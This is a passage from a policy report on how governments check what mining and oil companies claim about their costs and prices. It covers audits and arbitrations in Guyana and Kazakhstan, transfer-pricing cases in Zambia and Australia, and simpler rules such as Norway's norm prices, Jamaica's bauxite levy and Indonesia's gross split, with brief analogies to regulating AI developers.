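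Neither percentage should be applied to oil projects in general. Governments choose what to audit, and they may start with the largest projects or the ones they already suspect, which would make the typical company look worse than it is. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to claim costs carefully, so the worst claims may be in countries that never check. The disputed share also depends on how much proof the auditor requires. If IHS Markit had accepted the bare receipts for affiliate charges, the share would have been much lower with no change in ExxonMobil's practices.

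In Indonesia, the industry regulator, the government's internal auditors and the supreme audit agency all routinely examine contractors' costs. After years of argument over which costs contractors could recover, the government issued a list in 2008 of 17 types that they could not, and extended it to 24 in 2010. The list includes fines and the personal expenses of staff. Auditors now have to show only that a cost is on the list, without arguing that it was unreasonable.

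A list of forbidden categories of expense cannot settle whether a company paid too much for something legitimate, as ExxonMobil may have done for its drillship. The Guyanese contract had such a list, and the clear breaches that the auditors found were tiny, such as $3,084 for gifts. Indonesia later tried to avoid arguments about costs altogether by dropping cost recovery from some of its contracts.

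### Two rulings on Kazakhstan's claims

Kazakhstan has taken its disputes to binding arbitration. In January 2026 it won a case against the companies that run the Karachaganak oil and gas field, over costs that it argued they should not have recovered. The tribunal found the companies liable and rejected their defence that the claims were too late. Estimates of what Kazakhstan may gain range from $2bn to $4bn. Matveev (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan Is Not Celebrating Its Multi-Billion-Dollar Win*, cautions against treating the award as money already received. The two sides can still dispute how much the companies owe and how they will pay it.

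The same defence succeeded nine months later in the dispute over the Kashagan field, where Kazakhstan wanted to remove about $20bn from the costs that investors could recover. The Times of Central Asia's *Kashagan Arbitration* (2026), citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that a tribunal threw out some $12bn of this in October 2026 because the state had missed the deadline. The arbitrators did not examine whether the $12bn was justified, and claims over the other $8bn are going ahead.

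The rejected claims concerned spending from 2011 to 2015. Production at Kashagan began in 2013, stopped soon afterwards because gas was leaking from pipelines, and did not resume until 2016. Kazakhstan can therefore no longer challenge costs from the years of the failed start, when an auditor would have had good reason to ask who should pay for the repairs. Because of the ruling, nobody will decide whether the companies overcharged in those years, at least in this part of the case.

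It is hard to say why one tribunal accepted the time-limit defence and the other rejected it, because the Kashagan ruling is secret and the fields have separate contracts. The Kashagan case also includes allegations that about a dozen construction contracts, worth $10.7bn in total, involved inflated costs or conflicts of interest. Kazakhstan has also alleged bribery. The operator says the companies followed their contracts and Kazakh law. The proceedings could last until at least 2028, long after the companies spent the money.

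Kazakhstan has also used its powers outside the contract, but this has not produced a result any faster. It fined Kashagan's operator about $5.2bn over sulphur storage and resumed trying to collect the fine in September 2026. The operator is contesting the fine in a Kazakh court, and the foreign shareholders have started another arbitration. The operator says the tribunal in that case has ordered Kazakhstan not to collect the fine for now, but the justice ministry disputes whether the order can prevent collection.

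### What makes a finding stick

During the Guyana audit, ExxonMobil agreed to correct two errors, a $32,170 difference between the ledger and the cost statement and $263,899 of public affairs charges that the contract did not allow. Together they come to about 0.14 per cent of the disputed total. The company's own records and the contract were enough to prove both errors. ExxonMobil was likely to resist findings that depended on the meaning of "competitive" or on how much detail a receipt should contain.

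Stronger evidence is probably not enough, though. In Persia, the oil company chose to drop its pipeline claim and settle after an accountant examined it. Guyana's auditors produced far more detail, but ExxonMobil chose to contest their findings. When a company will not settle, the state needs someone who can issue a binding decision, and it has to bring its claims to that person in time. Kazakhstan did this at Karachaganak but was too late for most of its Kashagan cost claims. Guyana still has no expert to decide its dispute. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases and the money is still unpaid in all of the recent ones.

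It also matters who holds the money while a cost is in dispute. The Guyanese auditors treated undocumented costs as non-recoverable until the company proved them. In practice, though, the costs stayed in the cost bank, so the state bore the consequences of the missing documents. A regulator who asks an AI developer for a test record that no longer exists would similarly have to decide whether the developer may keep using the model in the meantime.

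Day and colleagues suggested that, until the two sides resolved the open items, Guyana could let the companies recover costs from an adjusted total that both sides had agreed on. If that total excluded disputed costs, ExxonMobil would have had a strong reason to find its invoices quickly and agree on an expert. But a government short of cash could then hold back valid costs by raising weak objections. A company could reasonably ask for interest on any cost the expert later upheld, and the state could ask for interest on any cost the expert removed.

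## Why were prices inside a company group so hard to check?

A mining company can report every tonne it ships and still understate its profit by selling the metal at a low price to another company in the same group. Setting prices for sales, services and loans between affiliates is called transfer pricing, and it is a normal part of international business because affiliates have to charge each other something. These prices don't change the group's total earnings before tax, but they determine which country taxes those earnings, so the group has a reason to report its profit where the tax rate is low.

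Suppose a mine sells 10,000 tonnes of copper to a trading affiliate abroad for $7,000 a tonne when the market pays $8,000, and the affiliate resells it at the market price. The low price moves $10m of profit out of the mine's country:

10,000 × ($8,000 − $7,000) = $10m

If a mining company sells minerals to a foreign affiliate for $10m less than they are worth, a host government that taxes profits at 30 per cent loses $3m. If the affiliate's country charges 10 per cent, the group pays $1m there and keeps the other $2m. An inspector who weighed every truck would not detect this, because the reported quantity is correct and the price is not.

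### The arm's length test

The usual remedy is to tax the mine as if it had charged an arm's length price, the price that unrelated parties would have agreed for the same deal. *Preventing Tax Base Erosion in Africa* (Readhead, 2016), a study of mining in five countries, reports that more than 100 countries refer in their laws to guidelines on arm's length pricing from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

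A tax official first has to establish that the two companies are related. In Zambia, they are related if one takes part, directly or indirectly, in the management, control or capital of the other. The official then works out what each company does and which risks it bears. A trader that finds buyers, charters ships and takes the loss when prices fall can justify a larger margin than one that only forwards invoices. Finally, the official looks for a similar deal between unrelated parties and adjusts its price for any differences.

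The adjustments cause most of the difficulty. Suppose the $8,000 in the example comes from another mine's sale to an unrelated smelter. That price included delivery to a port in Asia, which cost $150 a tonne, and the metal was slightly purer, which added $50. Without these, the price would have been $7,800. But the affiliate has also promised to buy everything the mine produces for ten years, and an independent buyer who did that might get a discount of $100 to $400. The arm's length price is then between $7,400 and $7,700, so the mine understated its profit by $4m to $7m and owes between $1.2m and $2.1m. If it had charged $7,450, the official could not have challenged it, even if the group had picked that price to save tax.

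Chambers and Partners' *Transfer Pricing 2026* (2026) lists five methods in the Zambian rules, including direct price comparison. For a service, an official can add a normal mark-up to the affiliate's cost of providing it. For a distributor, the official can compare its profit margin with those of independent distributors. These methods don't require an identical product, but they do require similar companies, and a country with three large mines may have no independent company that resembles any of them.

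### Four ways to move profit

The copper example involved a sale to a trading affiliate. Guinea had a similar problem with bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The Russian company Rusal operated a mine there, the port it used, and a refinery in Ukraine that took the ore. In 2014 Guinea's bauxite exports to Ukraine averaged just over $13 a tonne, while its exports to other countries averaged $32. Readhead reports that Guinean officials were not sure whether differences in quality justified the gap.

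A company group can also move profits through fees. A head office may charge a mine for management advice, or a purchasing company in South Africa may buy machinery for a mine in Ghana and add a fee. The official has to find out whether the affiliate did the work, what it cost, and whether an independent mine would have paid for it. Guyana's auditors often could not tell whether the work had been done, because receipts between ExxonMobil companies did not describe it.

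A company group can move profit out of a country by charging its subsidiary there high interest on a loan. The Australian arm of the oil company Chevron borrowed from its American subsidiary at 9 per cent without offering any security, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Glencore Investment Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2019). Chevron lost because the courts held that an independent borrower in its position would have offered security or a guarantee from its parent and paid less. On a $100m loan, paying 9 per cent instead of 6 would add $3m of interest a year and, at a 30 per cent tax rate, reduce tax by $900,000.

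Of the ways to shift profit within a group, hedging is probably the hardest to police. A mine that fears a fall in prices may agree in January to sell its December copper at $7,000 a tonne. If the market price reaches $8,000 by December, the mine has lost $1,000 a tonne on a genuine hedge. But if the other party is an affiliate, the group could wait to see which hedges had lost money and then assign those to the mine. To tell a genuine hedge from one assigned afterwards, an official needs proof of when the companies made the contract.

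| Channel | Evidence an official needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a trading affiliate | The affiliate's resale contracts; assays of the cargo | The trader abroad; the mine and the smelter |
| Management or procurement fee | Time records, suppliers' invoices, proof that the mine used the service | The head office or purchasing company |
| Loan | The terms, any guarantee, and what banks charge the group | The group's finance department |
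| Hedging | Dated contracts and any matching trades with outsiders | The group's trading arm and its brokers |

Most of these records are outside the mine's country. Zambia has changed its rules so that its tax agency can request an affiliate's contracts with outside buyers, according to *BEPS in Mining Case Study* (2024) by the IGF, an intergovernmental forum on mining. With the resale contract, an official can read the $8,000 directly instead of estimating it. Zambian officials still cannot search an office in Switzerland, so if the affiliate refuses the request, they probably have to put pressure on the mine.

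### Zambia against Mopani

Zambia's best-known transfer-pricing case shows what officials can do when some of the evidence is in their own country. Mopani Copper Mines sold copper to one of its shareholders, the Swiss commodity trader Glencore International AG. The Zambia Revenue Authority began comprehensive audits of mining companies in 2008 and extended Mopani's to cover these sales. Chumba (2020) writes in *Zambia* that Mopani's prices were very low compared with those of other Zambian mines.

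The auditors also had a better comparison in Mopani's copper sales to unrelated customers, including Chambishi and ZAMEFA. They found that Glencore paid significantly less than these customers, according to the African Tax Administration Forum's *Zambia court ruling against copper mining company is a victory* (2020). Because Mopani made both sets of sales, the auditors did not have to adjust for another mine's location or costs, although they might still have had to allow for differences in the contracts.

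Mopani replied that its prices followed the London Metal Exchange, where traders set a world price for copper, and that the tax agency had used the wrong data. It also said that the agency had ignored hedging agreements meant to reduce its exposure to price swings. Its main legal argument was that the agency had relied on a power that did not fit a dispute over transfer prices. That power, section 95 of the Income Tax Act, lets officials adjust a company's tax if they have reasonable grounds to believe that avoiding tax was a main purpose of a transaction. The Supreme Court disagreed with Mopani, holding that the relationship between the two companies and the audit's findings gave officials enough reason for suspicion (Chiteba, Mwango and Milunga, 2026, *Transfer Pricing 2026*). The court also refused to let Mopani rely on a report that would have reduced its bill (Hansen, 2020, *Zambian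 Court Affirms Copper Company's $13M Tax Bill*).

The Supreme Court of Zambia ruled for the state in *Mopani Copper Mines PLC v Zambia Revenue Authority* (2020) on 20 May 2020, about 12 years after the audits began. Mopani had to pay 240m kwacha, about $13m, within 30 days. About 100m kwacha of this was for 2006 to 2008 and 140m for 2008 to 2010, according to Lusaka Times' *Supreme Court Orders Mopani Mines To Pay Over K240 Million Tax Liability*.

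Sources give different dates for the tax tribunal's ruling against the company, which the company then appealed to the Supreme Court. The African Tax Administration Forum and Lusaka Times put the ruling in 2010, but OECD Development Matters' *Landmark Supreme Court victory in Zambia* (2020) dates it to December 2016. The later date is more likely, because the Supreme Court's reference numbers for the appeal are from 2016 and 2017. If it is correct, most of the delay came before the tribunal's ruling, and the final appeal took about three and a half years.

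Chumba credits the victory to years of training from the OECD and other organisations. Training may have helped the agency defend its case, but many of Zambia's reforms came too late to explain the original finding. The country set up a dedicated transfer-pricing unit in March 2016, published guidance for companies in 2018 and finished an audit manual in 2020. The African Tax Administration Forum, which advised the tax agency during the case, also had an interest in presenting the result as a success.

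Outside consultants had also raised doubts about Mopani's costs. An extract from Grant Thornton & Econ Pöyry's *Pilot Audit Report* (2010) calculated that fuel spending had more than doubled, which neither higher output nor higher fuel prices could explain. Such a calculation can help an auditor decide where to look, but it does not identify a false invoice. The auditors of the copper sales, by contrast, could point to particular customers who had paid more.

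### The same buyer in Australia

Glencore won a similar dispute in Australia over sales from the CSA copper mine in New South Wales from 2007 to 2009. The mine sold its entire output to Glencore International AG, the company that had bought Mopani's copper. The two sides agreed that the buyer and seller were related but disagreed about the price formula.

The CSA mine produced copper concentrate, a powder that a smelter has to refine into metal. Contracts for concentrate start from the exchange price of the copper in it and deduct a charge for smelting and refining. Until February 2007 the mine's deduction followed market rates. Then the two companies fixed it at 23 per cent of the copper price for three years. The mine's budget at the end of 2006 had forecast that the 2007 charges would be about 12 per cent of its copper revenue. With copper at $7,000 a tonne, a 12 per cent deduction is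 $840 and a 23 per cent deduction is $1,610. Glencore could also choose which period's average copper price to pay, and it already knew at least one of the averages when it chose.

The tax office replaced the new formula with the earlier one and limited Glencore's choice of periods. This added A$241m to the taxable income of Glencore's Australian business over the three years. The extra tax came to A$72m, plus A$20m of interest.

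Justice Davies rejected the whole claim in September 2019. She held that the tax office had to price the kind of contract the companies had signed and could substitute another kind only in unusual cases, such as a deal whose form hides its substance. Independent mines had accepted similar terms, some in contracts with Glencore itself. The 23 per cent charge was within the market range of earlier years, which ran from about 10 to 30 per cent of the copper price. The CSA mine was also deep and expensive to run, and its owner might reasonably have given up some expected revenue in return for a predictable margin.

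The tax office appealed. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v Glencore Investment Pty Ltd* (2020), two of the three judges jointly accepted that, on the forecasts of the time, the change might have been expected to reduce the mine's earnings. That was not enough, because the law required only a price that independent parties might reasonably have agreed, and there was likely to be more than one such price. The tax office pointed out that the comparable contracts covered different tonnages and dates, but the two judges thought this made the contracts weaker evidence, not worthless. The tax office's own expert objected to 23 per cent without proposing another rate.

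The two judges wrote that transfer pricing is "not an exact science". They worried that compliance would become "an impossible burden" if officials could return years later with an expert who disagreed. The tax office won only a minor point about freight, according to PwC's *ATO loses transfer pricing appeal* (2020). The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in May 2021.

Companies can fairly object to having their contracts judged in hindsight. The Canadian producer Cameco signed long-term contracts to sell uranium to its Swiss subsidiary. The price then rose sharply, which left much of the profit in Switzerland, but a Canadian court refused to judge the contracts by how they had turned out. The Australian tax office argued, also reasonably, that if officials must accept the type of contract a group has written for itself, the group controls the result. Under the Australian rulings,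 a company that chooses an unusual but recognised formula has a good chance of keeping it, as long as the numbers fall within a range that independent companies have used.

Australia's tax office lost even though it was well resourced, with senior barristers, several experts and an eleven-day trial. Its case and Mopani's seem to have ended differently largely because of the comparisons available, though two cases under different laws cannot prove this. Mopani had outside customers, whereas the CSA mine sold only to its parent, so the Australian judges had to imagine what an independent owner might have done. An AI regulator could look for a comparison like Mopani's in a developer's own records, for example between the test results it publishes for a model and those its staff rely on when deciding how to use the model internally.

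### Who has to prove the price

The company has most of the records, so it matters a lot which side has to prove its case. In Australia the company had to show that the tax office's assessment was excessive, and it did. Zambia's Supreme Court confirmed a similar rule on 20 August 2025 in a case involving the food company Nestlé.

Zambia's tax agency audited Nestlé's Zambian business because it had reported losses every year from 2010 to 2014, according to RegFollower, a tax news service. The agency concluded that the business should have made a profit and taxed it accordingly. The tax tribunal accepted that the agency had good reason to investigate but rejected its calculation. It objected to the agency's methods and to its use of comparable companies from unsuitable countries, according to TPguidelines' summary, *Zambia vs Nestlé Zambia Limited*.

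The Supreme Court set the tribunal's decision aside. Under section 106 of the Income Tax Act, an assessment stands unless the taxpayer proves it wrong, and the court required "cogent evidence" for that. Chiteba and colleagues describe two other findings that help officials. The agency could test linked transactions together instead of finding a separate comparison for each one. It could also demand documents from before 2018, when Zambia introduced detailed rules on transfer-pricing records, because its general powers already covered them. However, the court said that comparisons should come, as far as possible, from economies similar to Zambia's.

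This rule gives a company a reason to keep good records, because a missing document hurts the company. It could also reward lazy assessments. *Shaping the Future of Transfer Pricing in Zambia* (Chiteba, Mwango and Chisale, 2026) reports that before the Nestlé case, the agency sometimes took a profit margin from a few selected companies and applied it with little explanation. The paper welcomes the court's closer attention to what the Zambian business did, which risks it carried and whether its prices made commercial sense. A company still has to prove its case, but it now has specific points to argue.

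Zambian companies normally have to pay a disputed tax bill before they contest it, whereas ExxonMobil in Guyana could keep recovering disputed costs while the argument continued. But transfer pricing seems to be an exception. If a company appeals against an adjustment under Zambia's arm's length rule, the assessment legally dates from the final decision. A company with a weak case would then gain by appealing for as long as it could. The Nestlé ruling came more than ten years after the last of the losses that had prompted the audit.

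### Staff, data and law in five countries

Ghana, Guinea, Sierra Leone, Tanzania and Zambia all had trouble applying the arm's length principle to mines when Readhead studied them in 2015, often because their laws were incomplete. Countries had put the principle into their tax acts, but few had issued regulations on which records a company must keep or how to calculate an acceptable price. Some mining laws and contracts did not mention the general transfer-pricing rules, so a company could argue that it was exempt.

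There was also no data on comparable deals specific to African mining. Officials had to take figures from other regions and adjust them, which was expensive and often unconvincing. Hiring more staff does not solve this problem where there are no sales between independent companies to use as a comparison. The official in the copper example at least had one outside sale to start from. Without it, the official and the company would first have had to argue about whether a mine in Chile or Australia was similar enough.

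Staff shortages made both problems worse. Readhead cited early results from a survey of 26 African countries, which suggested that most could not implement transfer-pricing rules effectively. Tax officials often knew little about mining. The mining ministry's engineers knew what a mine needed to buy, but they worked in a separate agency and did not share that knowledge. The usual international advice was to create a specialist transfer-pricing unit. Readhead doubted that this suited every country, because a country with only a few multinational companies might benefit more from joint audits by tax and mining officials.

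The tax agencies could have done more with the powers they had. Some did not enforce their own reporting rules, so they began audits without documents that companies were already required to give them. In some countries, close relations between mining companies and political leaders also hindered enforcement and proper funding of the tax agency, which training would not fix.

Readhead therefore suggested that governments rely less on the arm's length test for some transactions. They could, for instance, cap management fees and interest deductions, or use reference prices, which they would take from public quotations regardless of the price the company reports.

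### How much money is missing?

The most quoted figure for Africa comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, which put illicit financial flows out of the continent at about $50bn a year. According to Readhead, who cites the figure, the Commission attributed a large proportion of it to false invoicing of trade by multinational companies. The figure covers all industries, so mining companies' share cannot be worked out from it. It also measures the money moved rather than the tax lost. For example, if false invoicing accounted for $30bn and all of that was untaxed profit, a 30 per cent tax would have raised $9bn.

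Even the estimates of money moved are often too high. Researchers usually estimate false invoicing by comparing one country's recorded exports with its trading partners' recorded imports and treating the gap as a sign of cheating. Much of the gap can have innocent causes. Import figures commonly include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, and a cargo that sails in December may arrive in January. Sales through commodity traders cause larger errors. The CSA mine sold its concentrate to a company in Switzerland, but the ships went to Asia. If Australian customs had listed Switzerland as the destination, Swiss customs would have recorded no matching import, and the whole value of the cargo would have looked like false invoicing.

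The same method can also miss real transfer mispricing. When a mine sells to its affiliate at $7,000 a tonne, both customs offices may record the same low price from the same invoice. Their figures then match, and the estimate leaves out the $10m of missing profit. The size of the gap in the trade figures is therefore weak evidence of whether mining companies underpaid.

Court awards are more reliable but cover very little. The $13m award against Mopani concerned one mine and one buyer over about four years, and officials had picked that company to examine because they already suspected its prices. A government that multiplied the award by its number of mines would be assuming that every mine priced its sales as Mopani did. It could make a better estimate by choosing a random sample of cargoes and obtaining the affiliate's resale contract for each, but it would need cooperation from the companies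 or from the tax authorities where the traders are based.

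## When did governments replace checking with a simpler rule?

Some governments stopped trying to work out what an affiliate should have paid and instead taxed something they could look up or measure. This makes the company's own figures matter less, but every version of this approach still requires officials to check something.

### Norway's official oil price

Norway taxes profits from oil production at 78 per cent and ordinary company profits at 22 per cent, so an oil company has a strong reason to sell crude cheaply to its own refinery. Undercharging by $1 a barrel on 10 million barrels would save it $5.6m in tax. Industriminne's *Gullfaks reference price* explains that Norway closed this loophole in 1975 by creating a Petroleum Price Board. The board estimates what independent companies would have paid for each crude, and oil companies use this "norm price", a form of reference price,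 to calculate their taxable income, whatever they charged.

The board meets every quarter to set prices for the previous quarter, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Petroleum Price Board and the norm prices*. It takes a five-day average of Dated Brent, a published price for North Sea oil, and adds or subtracts a differential for each field. On 1 January 2026 the average was $62.35 a barrel. The board added $2.05 for oil from the Alvheim field and subtracted $2.95 for oil from Balder, so their norm prices were $64.40 and $59.40.

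The norm price depends on the day a cargo is loaded, which removes any argument about when two affiliates agreed their price. In March 2026, the Brent average rose from $85.15 to $134.20 a barrel. Without the rule, a company that loaded 600,000 barrels on 31 March could have claimed that it fixed the price on 1 March, and reported $29m less income.

Officials still have to check the number of barrels and, because the tax is on profit, the company's costs. Setting the differentials also takes judgment. The differential for the Draugen field went from minus $1.95 in January to plus $2.15 in February. The Petroleum Price Board's *Norm Price for Crude Oil Produced on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2026) shows that the board relied partly on differentials that companies reported, along with consultants' estimates and published prices. The board changed its preliminary figures for three fields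 after receiving better information, and it set no price for two others. Companies had 30 days to appeal to the ministry.

The state probably benefits mainly from setting the price first. In Norway, a company that disagrees with the board's price has to show why it is wrong, whereas under an ordinary transfer-pricing rule officials have to show why the company's price is wrong.

### Public quotations for minerals

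In 2003 Argentina passed a rule for companies that exported grain, oil and other commodities through a foreign affiliate that was not the real buyer. The company had to calculate its tax using the publicly quoted price on the day of shipment. Tax officials call this the "sixth method", because Argentina added it to the five standard ways of applying the arm's length test. The idea was much older. A commission that the Argentine Senate created in 1934 found that a meat exporter was paying no tax in Argentina or Britain, and a senator then proposed taxing meat exports based on British prices, less freight and insurance.

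Argentina applied the rule only if the affiliate lacked "economic substance", such as real staff and enough business outside the group. This exception seems to have weakened the rule badly. South Centre's *Concepts and Practices of the ‘Sixth Method’ in Transfer Pricing* (2018) reports that companies' own upward corrections to their taxable income fell from 370m pesos in 2003 to 0.6m in 2008. The tax authority believed that companies had given their trading affiliates just enough substance to escape the rule, though they might instead have started charging proper prices.

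The South Centre also describes a study of eight soybean exporters that supports the authority's suspicion. From 2010 to 2013 the exporters' recorded prices were between 7 and 13 per cent below the quoted price at shipment, a gap of up to $1.5bn a year. But the study did not separate sales to affiliates from other sales, and an exporter that had honestly fixed its price months earlier in a rising market would also have recorded a price below the quoted one. In 2017 Argentina changed the rule so that exporters had to register their contracts or accept the quoted price.

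Zambia adopted a stricter version in 2008 to stop mining companies from underpricing their sales to affiliates, as Mopani had done. It applies to all sales of base and precious metals between affiliates, with or without economic substance, and uses the month's average price on a metal exchange. The online tax return fills in the quoted price automatically. *Using the Sixth Method to Simplify the Pricing of Related-Party Mineral Sales* (2022), by the intergovernmental mining forum (IGF) and the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), reports that one mining company in Zambia called the rule a "pragmatic approach" that made its tax more predictable.

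But the quoted price is for refined copper, and Zambia mostly exports unrefined products. Suppose copper costs $8,000 a tonne and a mine sells concentrate that is 30 per cent copper, of which a smelter can recover 95 per cent. The concentrate is worth:

30% × 95% × $8,000 = $2,280 a tonne

If the true copper content is 32 per cent, each tonne is worth $2,432, and on 100,000 tonnes the mine has understated its income by $15.2m without misreporting the price. Under the rule, officials still have to check the copper content, the recovery rate and the penalties that smelters charge for impurities, and Zambia's tax agency found all three hard to verify. The agency could get laboratory results for each export from a government database, but the companies supplied those results.

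A simple rule can also be unfair to the company. Zambian law does not let a mine deduct the smelter's processing charge from its sales revenue. If the charge is 12 per cent, the mine reports $2,280 a tonne but receives about $2,006. The buyer's country may refuse to recognise the Zambian price, in which case both countries tax the same profit.

Some minerals, such as bauxite, have no reliable quoted price. Officials in Guinea had struggled to explain the low price of bauxite sold to Ukraine, and in July 2022 the country began calculating its own reference price from international indices, quality and transport costs. A company now has to justify its price only if it sells to an affiliate for less than the reference price. The risk is that a company whose bauxite is worth more will sell at exactly the reference price.

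### Caps on interest and fees

A cap on interest limits the size of a deduction rather than fixing a price. Guj, Martin and Readhead (2017), in *Transfer Pricing in Mining with a Focus on Africa*, recommended limiting deductible interest to between 10 and 30 per cent of a company's earnings before interest and tax. Under a 30 per cent cap, a mine that earns $100m before interest and tax and pays its parent $45m of interest can deduct only $30m and pays tax on the other $15m. The tax authority doesn't have to work out how much interest a bank would have charged.

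A cap doesn't prevent overcharging below the limit. If the same mine paid its parent only $9m in interest, but $3m of that was an overcharge, it could still deduct the full $9m. The cap could also deny a legitimate deduction to a mine that borrowed heavily to dig its first pit. And officials still have to verify the earnings, which depend on the mine's sale prices and the fees it pays to affiliates.

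Governments can limit affiliate fees in a similar way. According to IGF and ATAF, Australia limits what a related marketing office can charge a mine to a return on the office's operating expenses. Officials don't have to judge what the marketing was worth, but they need to know what the office spent, which the corporate group has a reason to exaggerate.

### Jamaica taxes bauxite by the price of aluminium

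Jamaica tried two simple rules for taxing bauxite. In the 1960s a handful of aluminium companies mined it and sold it to themselves, so it had no real market price. Under the first rule, from 1966, the government assumed that the companies made $5 of profit on each ton they exported. But this did not cover bauxite that the companies refined in Jamaica, and they refined more and more of it there. *Taxation of Bauxite Resources, the Jamaican Model* (McCalla, 1977), whose author was Jamaica's assistant attorney general, reports that revenue fell from $2.50 a ton in 1970 to $1.82 in 1973.

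In May 1974 Prime Minister Michael Manley announced a levy on all bauxite mined in Jamaica, wherever the companies refined it. He tied it to the price of aluminium ingots, the first product in the chain with a reasonably representative price:

levy per ton of bauxite = 7.5% × price of a ton of aluminium ÷ 4.3

The division by 4.3 allows for the bauxite needed to make the metal. With aluminium at 39 cents a pound, a short ton of 2,000 pounds cost $780, so the levy was $13.60. McCalla's table gives $15.24, which is the result for a long ton of 2,240 pounds. On either figure, the companies paid more than five times as much as before. Carlton Davis, who helped design the levy, recalled in Go-Jamaica's *Bauxite Levy* that revenue rose from $25m to about $180m in the first year.

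With the formula, officials did not need to know the price of bauxite, the refineries' profits or the cost of mining, but they still needed the tonnage and the price of aluminium. Jamaica's *The Bauxite (Production Levy) Act* (1974) required companies to report both, and to list their aluminium sales to affiliates separately. The minister then set the average price. Each company also had to pay the levy on a minimum tonnage, even if it mined less. A company that mined only 80 per cent of its minimum therefore paid 25 per cent more per ton mined.

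Because the levy did not depend on costs, it was a heavier burden on bauxite that was expensive to mine and ship. Guyana copied the levy in 1974, at the same rate per pound of metal. But its bauxite was expensive because miners had to dig through more rock and companies had to transfer the ore between vessels, since large ships could not enter the country's rivers. McCalla wrote that Guyana's main foreign producer had stopped shipping bauxite, partly because of this burden, though politics also played a role.

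In Jamaica the companies protested but kept mining, though over the longer term they could build new capacity elsewhere. Dore (1987), in *Mineral Taxation in Jamaica*, argued that the levy had made Jamaican bauxite uncompetitive, called the consequences disastrous and recommended a tax on profits instead. Davis's favourable account covers the levy's first year, and Dore wrote 13 years after it began, so both could be right.

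A tax that is easy to calculate can still be hard to collect, as Jamaica's bauxite levy shows. Jamaica reduced the levy in late 1979. The act also allows the minister to waive it, and later governments did so to keep mines open. AL Circle's *Jamaica may not collect $1.9b for exempting bauxite levy* quotes an IMF estimate that the remaining exemptions cost more than 0.1 per cent of national income a year. In 2020 the mining minister confirmed that the levy's fund had received no payments for a year, according to the Jamaica Observer (2021).

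### Indonesia's gross split

Indonesia's auditors had argued with oil companies over costs for decades. On 13 January 2017 the government removed cost recovery from new production-sharing contracts. Under the new "gross split", the state and the company divided all the oil produced, and the company paid all its costs from its own share. Roach and Dunstan attribute the change mainly to political concern about the state's falling share of revenue. According to PwC Indonesia's *Gross Split PSCs*, the government also promised companies more freedom over spending and fewer delays in getting it approved.

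A gross split gives the company more reason to economise, because it keeps every dollar it saves instead of sharing the saving with the state. The company also cannot get a larger share of the oil by inventing costs. But the state takes the same share of the oil whether a field is cheap or expensive to run. The hypothetical fields below each sell $1,000m of oil. Under cost recovery, the state and the company share the profit equally. Under the gross split, the state takes 30 per cent of the oil. The example excludes income tax and royalties.

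| Cost of the field | State, cost recovery | Company's profit, cost recovery | State, gross split | Company's profit, gross split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $400m | $400m | $300m | $500m |
| $400m | $300m | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| $750m | $125m | $125m | $300m | −$50m |

The state loses $100m on the cheap field. On the expensive field, the state demands so much that the company would not develop it, so the state gets nothing. If the country also has an income tax, officials still have to audit costs to assess that tax.

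Indonesia tried to avoid this problem by adjusting the split for each field's circumstances, such as the depth of the reservoir. The adjustments used 13 parameters, and the government and the company could argue about each one. In September 2017, months after the reform, the government improved the terms for companies. Even so, Offshore Technology reported that the only major commitments so far had come from Pertamina, the state oil company.

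The government stopped requiring the gross split in July 2020 and let companies choose between the two systems, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt grants oil and gas companies flexibility over production sharing contracts* (2020). In August 2024 it cut the 13 parameters to five and raised the company's starting share of oil from 43 to 47 per cent. An energy ministry official explained that 15 of 26 contractors had asked for incentives or special treatment, according to VOI's *Attract Investors, Ministry Of Energy And Mineral Resources Issues Gross Split Regulation*. After adjustments, a company's share could reach about 75 to 95 per cent. The Jakarta Post's *New gross split rules may not be enough to win over* (2024) reported that some experts still doubted investment would increase much. Both kinds of contract were in use in 2026.

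Whether the reform raised revenue is unclear. Rizal and Murwani note that most research has measured its effect on contractors' profits instead. Ubaidillah (2020), in *Comparative Study of Gross Split and Cost Recovery Production Sharing Contracts*, found that cost recovery gave contractors better returns, which would help explain why companies were slow to sign the new contracts. Their reluctance may also have had other causes, because investment in oil depends on its price and on how much companies expect to find.

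### Revenue without knowledge

The 15 Indonesian contractors who asked for special treatment created a problem for officials, who would have to know what a field cost to decide whether it really was too expensive under the standard terms. Under cost recovery, the regulator had to review every cost that contractors submitted. *A Literature Review of Cost Recovery Practices in Production Sharing Contracts (PSC)* (Kurniawan, Yudha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a heavy burden that delayed approvals. But the reviews also gave officials a regular reason to look at what companies spent, and a gross split removes much of that reason.

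Jamaica had the same difficulty. An official could calculate the levy correctly for years without learning what it cost to mine a ton of bauxite or whether a refinery was making money. The minister needed those facts when a company threatened to close unless the government waived the levy. In 1975 Jamaica set up a separate body called the Jamaica Bauxite Institute to study the industry and advise the government in negotiations. In 2021 the finance minister asked for 244m Jamaican dollars from the levy's fund to pay for the institute's work.

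A government can use a simple rule and still require companies to report. Norway collects sales data from oil companies, and Jamaica's act lets officials enter a producer's premises and copy its books. But officials have less reason to use such powers when they can calculate the tax without them.

This trade-off may be acceptable to a finance ministry, which wanted revenue, but it looks much worse for AI oversight. A rule that applies to every model above a certain amount of training compute is easy to administer, like a levy on tonnage, but officials could enforce it perfectly without knowing what any of those models can do.

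## What did resident inspectors and government laboratories add?

Jamaican officials could calculate the bauxite levy from a tonnage and a published price. Tanzania tried to measure its minerals itself by posting inspectors at the mines and testing samples in a state laboratory. Its gold exports boomed after a new mining law in 1998, but the state's mining revenue fell from 21 per cent of the value of mineral exports in 1998 to 7 per cent in 2004, according to Readhead's *Improving Mining Revenue Collection*. New mines can deduct their construction costs before they pay tax on profits, which may explain part of the fall. The Tanzania Revenue Authority, the national tax agency, blamed poor monitoring.

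### A private assayer

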